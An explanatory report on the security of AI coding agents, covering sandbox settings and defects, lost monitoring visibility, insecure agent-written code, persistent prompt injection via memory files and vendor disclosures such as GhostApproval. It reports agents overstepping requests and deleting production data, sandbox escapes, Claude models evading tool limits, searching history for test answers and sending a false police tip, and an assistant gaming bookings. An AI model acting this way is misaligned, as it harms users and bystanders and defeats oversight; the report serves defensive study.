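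Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that the command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work. It recommends a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is a preview tool that applies the command sandbox's operating-system limits to the whole agent program.

When the boundary encloses the whole program, the program must reach the model from inside it. The team therefore has to add the model provider's address to an allowlist that shell commands share, and in the Cowork case the data left through that address. The team can give commands a shorter list by running the command sandbox inside the container, but in an unprivileged container this requires a setting that Anthropic says considerably weakens the inner sandbox.

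### Settings that weaken the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off unless the user enables it, while Codex applies one by default. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people, in which fewer than 40% of the 68 who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents through a professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and treats the result as anecdotal. If it is even roughly right, many developers still face most of the inherent risk.

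Turning the sandbox on does not guarantee that it runs. If a Linux machine lacks a required package, for example, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, which engineers call failing open. According to the May manual, Claude Code shows a warning when this happens, but the warning is little use if nobody is watching the session.

When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code can also request permission to retry it outside the sandbox. The request needs approval from the developer in manual mode or the classifier in auto mode, unless a rule already allows the command. A developer who let a download tool run without prompts, expecting the sandbox to confine it, has therefore also approved running it with full access.

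Anthropic provides settings that close these gaps, but each one stops something from working.

| Default in Claude Code | Setting that changes it | What it breaks or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox is off | `enabled` | Docker, many database clients and, on a Mac, Git over SSH fail inside it |
| Commands run unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start | `failIfUnavailable` | Claude Code exits on native Windows and on machines with missing packages |
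| The model can request an unsandboxed retry | `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, set to false | Developers must run some blocked commands themselves, such as Git merges that replace protected files |
| Commands can read most of the computer | `denyRead`, `credentials` or `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Tools can't use hidden files, such as the keys for Git over SSH |
| Other settings files can add readable paths | `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` | Only administrators can grant exceptions |
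| Users and projects can add network domains | `allowManagedDomainsOnly` | Developers get no prompt for a new host and must ask an administrator |

Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the team has to name each one or block whole directories. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, is more cautious with environment variables. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it removes those that look like credentials before each command runs.

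The last two settings in the table are necessary because Claude Code merges lists from the organisation, the developer and the project. If administrators block commands from reading the home directory but a developer's settings allow the folder that holds cloud credentials, Claude Code applies the rule with the narrower path, so commands can read the credentials. With `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` on, Claude Code ignores the developer's entry.

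Administrators cannot similarly lock the list of commands that run outside the sandbox or the list of writable folders. If they disable unsandboxed retries centrally, Claude Code ignores additions to these lists from a project's files but still accepts them from a developer's personal settings. Before version 2.1.285, it did not ignore every project setting that loosened the sandbox, even when administrators had disabled these retries.

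Developers often have a good reason to add exceptions. A team that uses Docker has to run some Docker commands outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. Some of these commands run instructions from a project file that the agent can edit, so the agent could change what happens outside the sandbox. Excluding one specific command instead of every Docker command reduces this risk, but the developer still has to check the file's instructions.

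Codex has tighter defaults, but its network access and its filtering proxy have separate switches. According to OpenAI, a user who turns on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted outbound access. Codex's sandbox may also fail inside a container. In that case, OpenAI advises teams to switch the sandbox off and have the container provide the isolation, but warns that a malicious project could steal anything inside the container, including Codex's credentials.

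GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced central control of the Copilot agent's firewall in April. By default, repository administrators still decide whether to use the firewall and can allow extra hosts for their own repository. Organisation owners can lock both choices, after which repository administrators must ask an owner to add a host.

### Defects in checks and isolation

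The Cowork proxy fits a wider pattern at Anthropic, where standard isolation software held in every deployment and the parts the company had added failed. Anthropic attributes the difference to the years well-resourced attackers have spent testing the standard software.

Claude Code had a clearer defect at start-up. It asks developers whether they trust the folder when they open an unfamiliar project, but it used to read the project's settings before asking. An attacker could put a hook in those settings, and Claude Code would run it when a developer opened the project, perhaps only to review a proposed change. Anthropic received three reports of similar flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running anything from the project's configuration.

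The command sandbox could not have restricted such a hook, because hooks run outside it. A container around the whole agent program would have limited the damage to whatever was inside the container.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) lists related flaws involving settings files in Copilot, Codex, Cursor and the code editor Zed, so the problem extends beyond Anthropic. Anthropic is also still moving its checks. On 30 October, it made one of Claude Code's review commands check whether the user trusts the folder before running Git. A week later, it stopped Claude Code from registering plugin sources in additional folders until the user agrees to trust those folders.

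Many other defects arise when an agent program tries to judge a command from its text. *ParseGap* (2026) tested eight production coding agents and traced the failures to 17 root causes. Two were permissive defaults for unattended sessions, and the other 15 were defects. In seven of these defects, the program that checks a command interprets it differently from the shell that runs it. Five involved particular utilities, environment variables or redirected input and output, one let a permission rule wrongly override another, and only two concerned confinement or the classification of dangerous commands.

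This pattern supports Anthropic's view that the newer, custom parts are the weak ones. But the researchers looked for differences between what agents authorise and what shells execute, so they were bound to find mostly defects of that kind.

Lists of forbidden commands are hard to get right. Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. The last revision added no new command names, but it fixed the rules for fifteen commands that had been blocked on a folder but not on a single file. The rules also interrupted legitimate work. Of 64 refusals over seven weeks, 54 stopped a whole line of chained commands because one of them matched a rule. An operating-system sandbox is more reliable here because it checks which file a process opens, however the agent wrote the command.

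Standard isolation can fail too. A flaw in the host's kernel may let a command escape from a container or an operating-system sandbox to the rest of the computer. An attacker who controls a virtual machine must still break through the hypervisor. Prasakis considers containers weaker than small virtual machines, but does not rank macOS's built-in sandbox against them because the ranking depends on the threat model.

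Capable agents may also find flaws nobody has told them about. Prasakis cites an incident in which an autonomous agent system at OpenAI exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to complete a task. A sandbox's long record of resisting human attackers is therefore less reassuring than it used to be.

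The number of remaining defects is hard to estimate. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found that researchers study isolation, access control and timing flaws in separate papers that rarely cite one another. Installing updates promptly is the main protection against known defects. An update can also widen what runs outside the sandbox, as the November change to mods did, so the release notes are worth reading too.

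### What endpoint monitoring loses

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors which programs start, which files they open and where they connect, and it can raise an alarm or stop a program during an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked Anthropic why their EDR software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The software could detect only the hypervisor process, because the isolation that contains Claude also keeps the host's monitoring tools out.

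Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. If a hijacked agent spends ten minutes copying customer files, EDR software might stop it in the first minute, but a log retrieved that evening can only help the team find out which files the agent copied. The team also has to rely on the product's own record instead of an independent one.

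A company that builds its own virtual machine can install monitoring software inside it, but an agent that gained full control of the machine could switch that software off. The company should therefore also monitor the machine's network traffic from outside. Anthropic planned for the same problem in Cowork, where two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working after such a takeover.

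Anthropic later moved Cowork's local connectors out of the virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit there. Administrators can now treat them like any other installed software, but the virtual machine no longer confines them.

The operating-system sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex largely avoid this loss of visibility because sandboxed commands remain ordinary processes on the computer. A company with good EDR software may reasonably prefer these sandboxes to a virtual machine for work that a developer supervises, even though they protect less well against a kernel flaw.

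### The sandbox in each configuration

In the offline configuration, commands are offline only while the sandbox is running. If a team builds this configuration with Claude Code and the sandbox fails to start, commands run with the developer's full network access. The team needs to set `failIfUnavailable` and should turn off unsandboxed retries. Hooks have full network access even when the sandbox is running. Codex's defaults are closer to the reference version, but a kernel flaw could still let a command escape the sandbox.

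The allowlisted configuration depends on more custom code and settings, because a proxy has to decide whether to allow each connection and several people may be able to add to the list. Locking the domains and readable paths prevents most accidental widening of access. Local connectors and hooks run outside the command sandbox unless the team puts the whole agent program in a container. On a Mac, containers usually run inside a virtual machine, so this may also hide the agent from the company's EDR software.

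A cloud session in Claude Code runs the whole agent, including its file tools and hooks, in a virtual machine, so a mistaken setting can't expose the developer's disk. The vendor runs the machine, so the customer usually can't install its own EDR software or fix defects, and has to rely on the vendor's logs and updates.

An organisation that hosts the sandbox itself can choose a virtual machine and put its own monitoring inside. It also becomes responsible for isolation, outgoing connections and Git credentials. Anthropic leaves the same responsibilities to customers who supply their own machines for cloud sessions. An agent that escapes is already inside the organisation's network, where other servers may accept its connections. A custom proxy is the kind of component that failed at Anthropic, so a team without specialists to maintain one should use established software and write as little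 of its own as possible.

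## Harm inside the permitted area and in the work handed over

Even a sandbox with no gaps or defects protects only what is outside it. An agent that can edit a project can also delete or corrupt it, and an agent with a database password can do anything that password allows. The sandbox also has no control over the finished code once people and programs outside start using it.

### Damage to the project

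Anthropic designed Claude Cowork's virtual machine on the assumption that a compromised agent could damage the folder the user had chosen. Cowork can make that folder read-only or forbid deletion. But a coding agent can't do its job in a read-only project, and a ban on deletion doesn't stop it from overwriting a good file with a bad one.

Rules about individual files have a similar limit. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested rules that set which files an agent could create, change or delete. The rules could not prevent every unintended edit inside a file the agent was allowed to change. For example, an agent asked to fix one function might change the inputs of another function and break all the code that calls it.

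Version control lets a developer undo most harmful edits an agent makes in the project folder. But the project's history usually sits in that same folder, where the agent may be able to damage it too, and teams often exclude local databases and password files from version control. A team therefore needs a recent copy of both the history and the excluded files somewhere the agent can't write.

Agents can cause this kind of damage without any attacker. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four products harmless requests and recorded what else the products did. One request was to tidy a folder of five files: two junk files, two project files, and an old settings file with the only copy of the production database's address and an access key. Three of the four products deleted the settings file.

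The researchers ran about 7,500 tests on 500 scenarios, with permission gates switched off. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI went beyond the request in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, so a team can change this risk considerably without changing its model. Every scenario contained a trap, so the rates are useful for comparing products but don't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

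The wording of the request also mattered. Claude Code never overstepped in a set of scenarios where the request spelled out what it could touch. When the researchers removed that passage and changed nothing else, its rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%.

### Credentials that allow more than the task needs

Qu and colleagues cite two cases in which agents destroyed real data. In 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026, an agent in Cursor erased PocketOS's production database and the backup on the same volume during a migration. A network allowlist can't prevent such a loss if the agent needs access to the database for its task.

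Hiding the credential from the agent doesn't prevent misuse. Claude Code's credential masking stops a command from stealing a key, but the command can still use the key to delete records.

Clinton recommends removing the delete action from an agent's tools if a deleted database is the outcome an organisation fears most. This works for a connector that lists each action separately, but less well for a coding agent with a shell. Clinton acknowledges that Claude Code could delete a production resource with an engineer's own command-line tools. Giving the agent a read-only database account is more reliable, because the agent cannot delete anything through that account, whatever command it runs.

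### Actions nobody requested

Narrow permissions can also allow more than the people who granted them expected. Anthropic uses an agent to help respond to production incidents. Clinton explains that it could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft new documents. The security team thought the worst outcome would be a few mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel.

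In November 2025, the team moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and kept its tools, permissions and instructions the same. During an incident, the agent found the cause in an error trace before the human responder arrived. It then used the chat system to ask another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. The second agent submitted a pull request, and a person reviewed it before releasing the fix to production.

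The fix was welcome, and Anthropic has since made this kind of cooperation part of its normal incident response. But the original assessment had missed that permission to post in the chat had always included the ability to give work to other agents there, which the older model had never used.

Clinton concludes that organisations should limit access and actions instead of relying on what they believe the current model can do. If a team keeps a risky permission because the model seems too weak to exploit it, the next upgrade may make the model capable of doing so without anyone changing a setting. Human review still worked in this case because it applied to every code change, whoever had requested it. An assessor should also list the other agents that an agent can message and count their permissions as part of its blast radius.

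More capable models do not necessarily reduce this risk. According to Anthropic, they make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. One Claude model, for example, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour by Claude models on other people's websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get past limits in a web-fetching tool and submitted a sensitive form that they should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

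According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police tip form. Submitting a form is an ordinary use of a website, so a rule that lets an agent visit the site will usually let it submit the form too.

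Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred. The cases therefore show what can happen but not how often. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

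Ordinary users have had similar problems. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) used the case to warn about specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. An organisation that assesses only the harm to its own systems would overlook people like the other customer, who had never agreed to any risk from the assistant.

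### From the sandbox to other machines

The agent's work also leaves the sandbox through normal development. When a developer merges a change, build servers run it and customers may receive it. If the agent has added a library, colleagues who install the project also download that library, and its installation script may run with their full access.

Code editors and other tools on the developer's computer also open project files, and some treat the contents as settings or commands. These tools run outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, researchers found in July 2026 that handing files to such tools could bypass the sandbox in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity.

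A team can reduce this risk by opening the agent's work inside a container or virtual machine, where the developer's tools also have limited access. It can also require a person to approve changes to settings files, build scripts and the list of libraries before any program outside the sandbox uses them. These files are usually few and rarely change, so a reviewer can read them more carefully than a change of several thousand lines. Pinning each library to an exact version stops it from changing later, but doesn't help if that version is already malicious.

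### Code that works but is not secure

An agent can also create a vulnerability while doing what the user asked. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

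The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The highest rate for code that was both working and secure was 25.1%, from Claude Fable 5. The researchers repeated the tasks with four of the models after adding one sentence that asked for secure code.

| Model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
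| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Without the reminder, about 72% of the working solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol were vulnerable. A developer who relied on functional tests alone would have accepted all of them. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a service for importing uploaded archives, ran 33 of its own checks on it and fixed a bug. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests.

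Every task behind these figures came from a place where earlier developers had made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult cases. Most code offers fewer opportunities for such mistakes, so the figures don't show that three-quarters of all agent-written code is vulnerable.

The agents did best on memory errors, which a simple check next to the relevant code can often prevent. They produced working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts at those tasks, but in only 0.7% of attempts at tasks where the program had to withhold certain information. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to unstated policies, since the specification did not identify which data was private. The general reminder hardly helped with this kind of flaw. Stating the policy itself, such as "customers may see only their own orders", would probably work better, though the researchers did not test this.

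Existing security flaws in a project make coding agents more likely to add new ones. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave five models the same 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, once with secure versions of similar code elsewhere in the project and once with insecure versions. The share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average with the insecure versions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

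The researchers chose tasks with very similar code nearby, so the effect will be weaker in many other places. In a second test, on 96 web applications where the nearby code was unrelated to the task, insecure nearby code lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4 percentage points. Telling one model to follow the project's existing style doubled the decline from 4.5 to 9 points. Many teams put such an instruction in their project files, and they should fix known flaws before telling an agent to imitate the code.

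The evidence is mixed on whether agents write more vulnerable code than people do. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real developers' sessions, an automatic scanner flagged vulnerabilities in agent-written commits at about 3.8 times the rate for human-only ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents with human ones and found no class of vulnerability that was more common in the agents' work overall. Passwords and keys written directly into code appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones, although Claude Code's rate was 3.3%.

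The two studies sampled different kinds of work, and developers may have cleaned up some of the code before proposing it in a pull request. Both depend on automatic detection, which misses many flaws. Even if agents and people make mistakes at the same rate, a team that merges three times as much code will have more flaws to find.

### How many flaws a review finds

One easy check is to ask the agent to review its own work. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The models could evidently recognise many of these mistakes but had not applied that ability while writing the code.

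*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The reviewers had access to the rest of the project but no hint about the flaw. To get credit, a reviewer had to explain the cause correctly. The weakest found 32.5% of the flaws and the strongest found 78.1%.

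In 68% of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. Such a comment might lead a careful developer to the flawed lines, but it could also lead the developer to fix something harmless and assume the file was safe.

The eight reviewers together still missed 23 of the 265 flaws. If their errors were independent, multiplying their miss rates would give the share that all eight should miss, which is 0.02%, or about 0.05 of a flaw. The actual number is more than 400 times higher because the reviewers missed many of the same flaws, as permission gates do with dangerous requests. Adding more reviewers of the same kind therefore soon stops helping, and the four best found all but one of the flaws that the eight found between them.

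Specialised review tools had mixed results. A model using OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model without it, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code tool improved Claude Opus 5.5's result by 7.7 points, but at about ten times the cost.

These rates may not apply to agent-written code, because Yang and colleagues used changes from established projects written in C, C++ and Rust. They didn't measure false alarms, because they couldn't be sure that a finding unrelated to the known flaw was wrong. Human reviewers had let all 265 changes through, but the benchmark contains only flaws that reached the project, so it doesn't show how many other flaws reviewers had caught.

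*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing when there was any. A company can require a person to review every change, as Anthropic does for its internal agent. According to Clinton, that agent wrote more than half of the code in Anthropic's pull requests by July 2026. Reviewers need enough time to read that much code, or they will approve changes without much scrutiny.

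### Instructions that return in later sessions

An agent's output can also include instructions for its own future sessions. Coding agents keep standing guidance in plain text files, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex, and some agents write to such files themselves. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agents' source code, Gemini CLI has a tool that adds memories to a file, and Cline can create new rule files. Both load these files into the instructions for later sessions.

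An agent that reads a web page with a planted instruction may save the instruction as a note about how the project works. The next session will load the note as trusted guidance, even if the attacker has taken the page down and the agent no longer has network access. If the file containing the note is part of the repository, colleagues' agents will load it too. Cline also reads rule files written for other products, so one bad file can affect several different agents.

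*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested this kind of attack on Claude Code and OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. On average, the attacks got hostile instructions into memory in 66.9% of attempts on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw. A defensive prompt substantially reduced these rates but gave little protection once the instructions were in memory. A team that discovers an injection should therefore inspect or restore the memory files before restarting the agent.

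Some agent memory applies to all of a user's projects. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which a malicious package altered a developer's own memory files and settings. The package's instructions then persisted across all projects and after restarts, so restoring one repository would not remove them.

A persistent instruction doesn't always achieve what the attacker wants. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) placed hostile files in 36 coding tasks to make agents leave out security checks. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. A drop of eight points is only about three of the 36 tasks, so the study is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

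The same study found that Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages to the developer. OpenCode mentioned it almost exclusively in its reasoning, which developers may never read. A more dependable safeguard is to keep instruction files under version control and have a person approve every change to them. User-level memory needs a separate check because it is outside the repository.

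### What remains in each configuration

This risk is present in all four configurations, because each one lets the agent change the project and lets somebody use the result.

The offline configuration protects outside services from the agent's commands, but it does not make the agent's code any safer. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested had no network access and still wrote vulnerable code in most tasks. The developer's tools also share the project folder with the agent, so a hostile or faulty file can affect the computer as soon as one of those tools opens it. The team should keep backups outside the writable folders and check settings and build files before the developer's tools open them.

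In the allowlisted configuration, the agent can also cause harm through approved connectors to other services, for example by closing a customer's ticket or deleting a shared document. An approval gate may stop some of these actions, but accounts with narrow permissions limit the damage even when the gate fails. The agent can also add new libraries during a task, so the team needs to review the list of libraries before colleagues install them.

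A cloud session can't delete files on the developer's disk. If the agent's credentials let it write only to a separate branch, the main copy of the project is also safe until somebody merges the change. The review before the merge has to catch every problem, because there is no earlier check. If the repository contains a hostile instruction file, the next copy will contain it too, even on a clean machine.

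Self-hosting keeps the agent away from other organisations' websites, but the agent may still be able to reach internal databases and build servers. Code quality also varies by model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the open model Kimi K3 produced working, secure code for 16.4% of tasks, compared with 25.1% for Claude Fable 5. Both rates are low enough that teams still need to review the code for security.

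## How vendors and government agencies state the remaining risk

Vendors admit many of the risks described so far, but customers have to look for these admissions in several kinds of document. The customer usually carries the remaining risk whichever kind of document the vendor uses, but the choice affects how much the customer learns and whether they learn it early enough to act.

| Form | What the customer learns | Who carries the remaining risk |
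|---|---|---|
| Limitations in a manual | What a control does not cover, and often which setting helps | The customer, who can change the settings |
| Warning at first use | That some kind of harm is possible | The user who clicks through |
| Risk table in a system card | Which risks the vendor tested, and sometimes a failure rate | The customer, mostly when reviewing the agent's work |
| List of known issues | Which attacks work now, and under which settings | The customer, until the vendor fixes them |
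| Report declined as outside the threat model | Which attacks the vendor does not promise to stop | The customer, with no date for a fix |

### Manuals, warnings and system cards

A manual's description of a limitation is most useful when it comes with a setting that reduces the risk. For example, the Claude Code manual describes how much of the disk sandboxed commands can read, so an administrator who has read it can block the folders that hold keys. A customer who never reads the manual is exposed to the same risk without knowing it.

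GitHub's manual page on the Copilot cloud agent lists five risks and the countermeasures for each. To guard against unwanted changes to the code, GitHub lets the agent push to only one branch and doesn't let it approve or merge a pull request. The person who asked for the pull request can't approve it either. By default, automated workflows don't run on the agent's code until somebody with write access agrees. Customers can check each of these limits in their own repositories.

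The page is less informative about leaks and prompt injection. GitHub acknowledges that the agent could leak code and other sensitive information, "either accidentally or due to malicious user input", and names its firewall as the countermeasure. It describes the firewall's gaps, such as connectors, in another part of the manual. To counter prompt injection, GitHub filters out hidden text, such as comments that aren't displayed, but an instruction in visible text would pass this filter. GitHub lists a countermeasure beside each of the five risks without stating how much of each risk remains, so a reader could easily conclude that it has dealt with all five.

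Warnings at first use are much vaguer. Google's Antigravity, a code editor built around an agent, asks users who open an unfamiliar folder whether they trust its authors. According to *Forced Descent* (2025), by the security firm Mindgard, the dialog warns that the files' content may lead the agent to take unsafe actions, which could result in stolen or lost data. Mindgard objects that users have little real choice, because the agent never finishes loading if they decline. In Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor on which Google built Antigravity, most features still work in an untrusted folder. A click on "trust" in Antigravity is therefore weak evidence that a user judged the folder safe, because they may simply have wanted to use the product.

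Google's terms of use went further than the dialog. Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025) reported that the terms at launch said Antigravity "is known to have certain security limitations", including data theft and unauthorised code execution. The terms in force in May 2026 made users "solely responsible" for what the agent does, deciding whether it suits the task, the access they give it and supervising it in production. Some business customers have separate terms that their administrator accepted.

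PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes Google's approach as a disclaimer about existing risks. That criticism is fair because users who accept responsibility for the agent's actions have no figures on how often the agent follows planted instructions, and they can't fix the editor.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) gives figures for some of the remaining risks of the original cloud version of Codex, which ran a model called codex-1 without internet access. It lists four risks: a user might ask for something harmful, such as malware; an attacker might inject a prompt; the agent might make a mistake; and it might claim to have finished a task when it had not. The model ignored 98% of the attacks in OpenAI's prompt injection test. In artificial cases where it could not complete the task, it admitted this 85% of the time, up from 15% before special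 training.

A customer can use a stated failure rate for planning, but the rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Some of the injection attacks tried to make the model stop work or print a set phrase, which is far less harmful than stealing credentials.

OpenAI also said that, with the network off, injected text could still come from the repository, its dependencies and the environment the user had configured. It added that an agent on the user's own computer could accidentally destroy data in any folder it could write to. The card, including its 98% figure, described a different set-up from Codex running on a laptop. OpenAI relied on users to catch what its own controls missed, naming their review of the finished changes as a countermeasure for every risk except harmful requests.

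### Google's known issues for Antigravity

Google released its Antigravity code editor on 18 November 2025, and researchers began reporting security flaws almost at once. Johann Rehberger described five in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Google had built the editor on licensed code from another product, Windsurf, and Rehberger had reported some of the same flaws to Windsurf in May. According to Rehberger, Google began publishing a list of known issues only after the reports came in.

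The list had two entries. The first was data theft, in which hostile text in source code or other content could lead the agent to leak data from the user's files. Google conceded that although the agent was cautious with sensitive files, "there's no enforcement". The second was code execution, in which such text could lead the agent to run commands. This entry applied when users let the agent run commands automatically, either at its own discretion or with few exceptions. Google still wanted reports of code execution that happened with automatic execution switched off.

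Willison (2025) noted in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that the listing made both issues ineligible for rewards under Google's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers who report new flaws. Google said it was working on fixes. In the meantime, Willison advised giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

Customers who found this list learned far more than they could from the first-use dialog, including which setting exposed them to code execution. But Google also used the list to decide which reports to investigate. On 19 November, Mindgard reported a flaw that gave a hostile project lasting control of the editor. Google closed the report two days later as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and pointed to the list. Mindgard replied that neither entry described the flaw, which could be exploited even with automatic execution off,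 and Google reopened the report the same day.

On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the data theft entry. It had mentioned only leaks through formatted text that the agent displays, but now covered "multiple vectors", including the agent's tools. Later that day, Google told Mindgard that it had passed the flaw to the product team.

The wider entry was a more accurate warning, since the original understated the risk. But it could also cover more flaws that Google might otherwise have fixed individually, and researchers have less reason to look for such flaws if they expect no reward.

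Google has since fixed several individual flaws. In January 2026, the firm Pillar Security reported a prompt injection flaw that worked even in Antigravity's most restrictive mode. Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. Google also added an operating-system sandbox for the agent's commands, at first only on macOS. DeepakNess, a blogger, quotes Google's documentation as stating that the sandbox is off by default. Version 2.1.1, released in June, made the agent ask before it opens certain sensitive folders in strict mode, according to a forum reply to Erick_Joseph, in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*

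The list of known issues remained in place after at least the first of these fixes. In March, *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quoted the list's request for reports where automatic execution is off. It is unclear whether Google has removed either entry since then. A team that uses Antigravity should assume that both entries still apply, switch automatic execution off, and turn on the sandbox and strict mode.

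### GhostApproval and Anthropic's threat model

In July 2026, *GhostApproval*, by the cloud security company Wiz, disclosed a flaw in six coding agents. A file that seems to belong to the project can point to a sensitive file elsewhere, so a developer may change the sensitive file by approving an edit that looks harmless. Wiz had reported the flaw to the vendors between February and March.

| Product | Date of Wiz's report | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 | Time from report to fix |
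|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Fixed on 27 May | 83 days |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | Fixed on 22 May | 85 days |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fixed on 5 June | 98 days |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged, no fix | None yet |
| Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June, no fix | None yet |
| Claude Code | 14 February | Declined as outside the threat model | Disputed |

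Researchers usually keep a flaw private while vendors work on it, so customers of Amazon, Google and Cursor were exposed to this risk for about three months without knowing. Customers of Augment and Windsurf learned of the flaw on the same day as potential attackers and had no update to install.

Anthropic replied within a day that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model". It reasoned that users must confirm they trust a folder before Claude Code starts a session there, and that in Wiz's scenario they also approve the edit. Anthropic considers both decisions the user's own. This position is consistent with its decision to fix the start-up flaws in Claude Code, because those took effect before the user agreed to trust the folder.

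Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information. When it tested Claude Code, the real target appeared in the model's reasoning, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless filename. Wiz called such consent "formally present but substantively empty". It left open whether a tool should protect users from deceptive projects, but said most vendors had treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it. Only three of the six had fixed it by then, though Anthropic was the only one to dispute it.

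Wiz has the better argument. Claude Code could work out where the edit would go, while the developer had only the prompt to judge by. The developer's earlier decision to trust the project doesn't make up for this, because a developer can reasonably trust a project enough to open it without checking where every file in it leads. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions that Google owns Wiz, which is a possible conflict of interest, though Wiz did rate the flaw in Google's own product as critical.

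On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that Claude Code had warned users about such files since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Anthropic said it had added the warning after an internal review, and that an earlier message declining to comment had been an automatic reply. However, Wiz lists a later release, version 2.1.42, as affected, and confirms the warning only for versions from 2.1.173. Both accounts could be true if the warning missed some cases at first, but Wiz does not explain the difference.

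Current versions of Claude Code warn the user, so the dispute now matters mainly for older copies. The flaws that Amazon and Cursor fixed have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue that security software uses to find outdated programs. The flaw in Claude Code has none, so a company's scanner may not flag an old installation.

A clear refusal is still more useful to a customer than no answer, because a team that knows Anthropic's position can open unfamiliar projects in a container. Augment and Windsurf had stopped responding by the time of publication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, so their customers could not tell whether a fix was days or months away.

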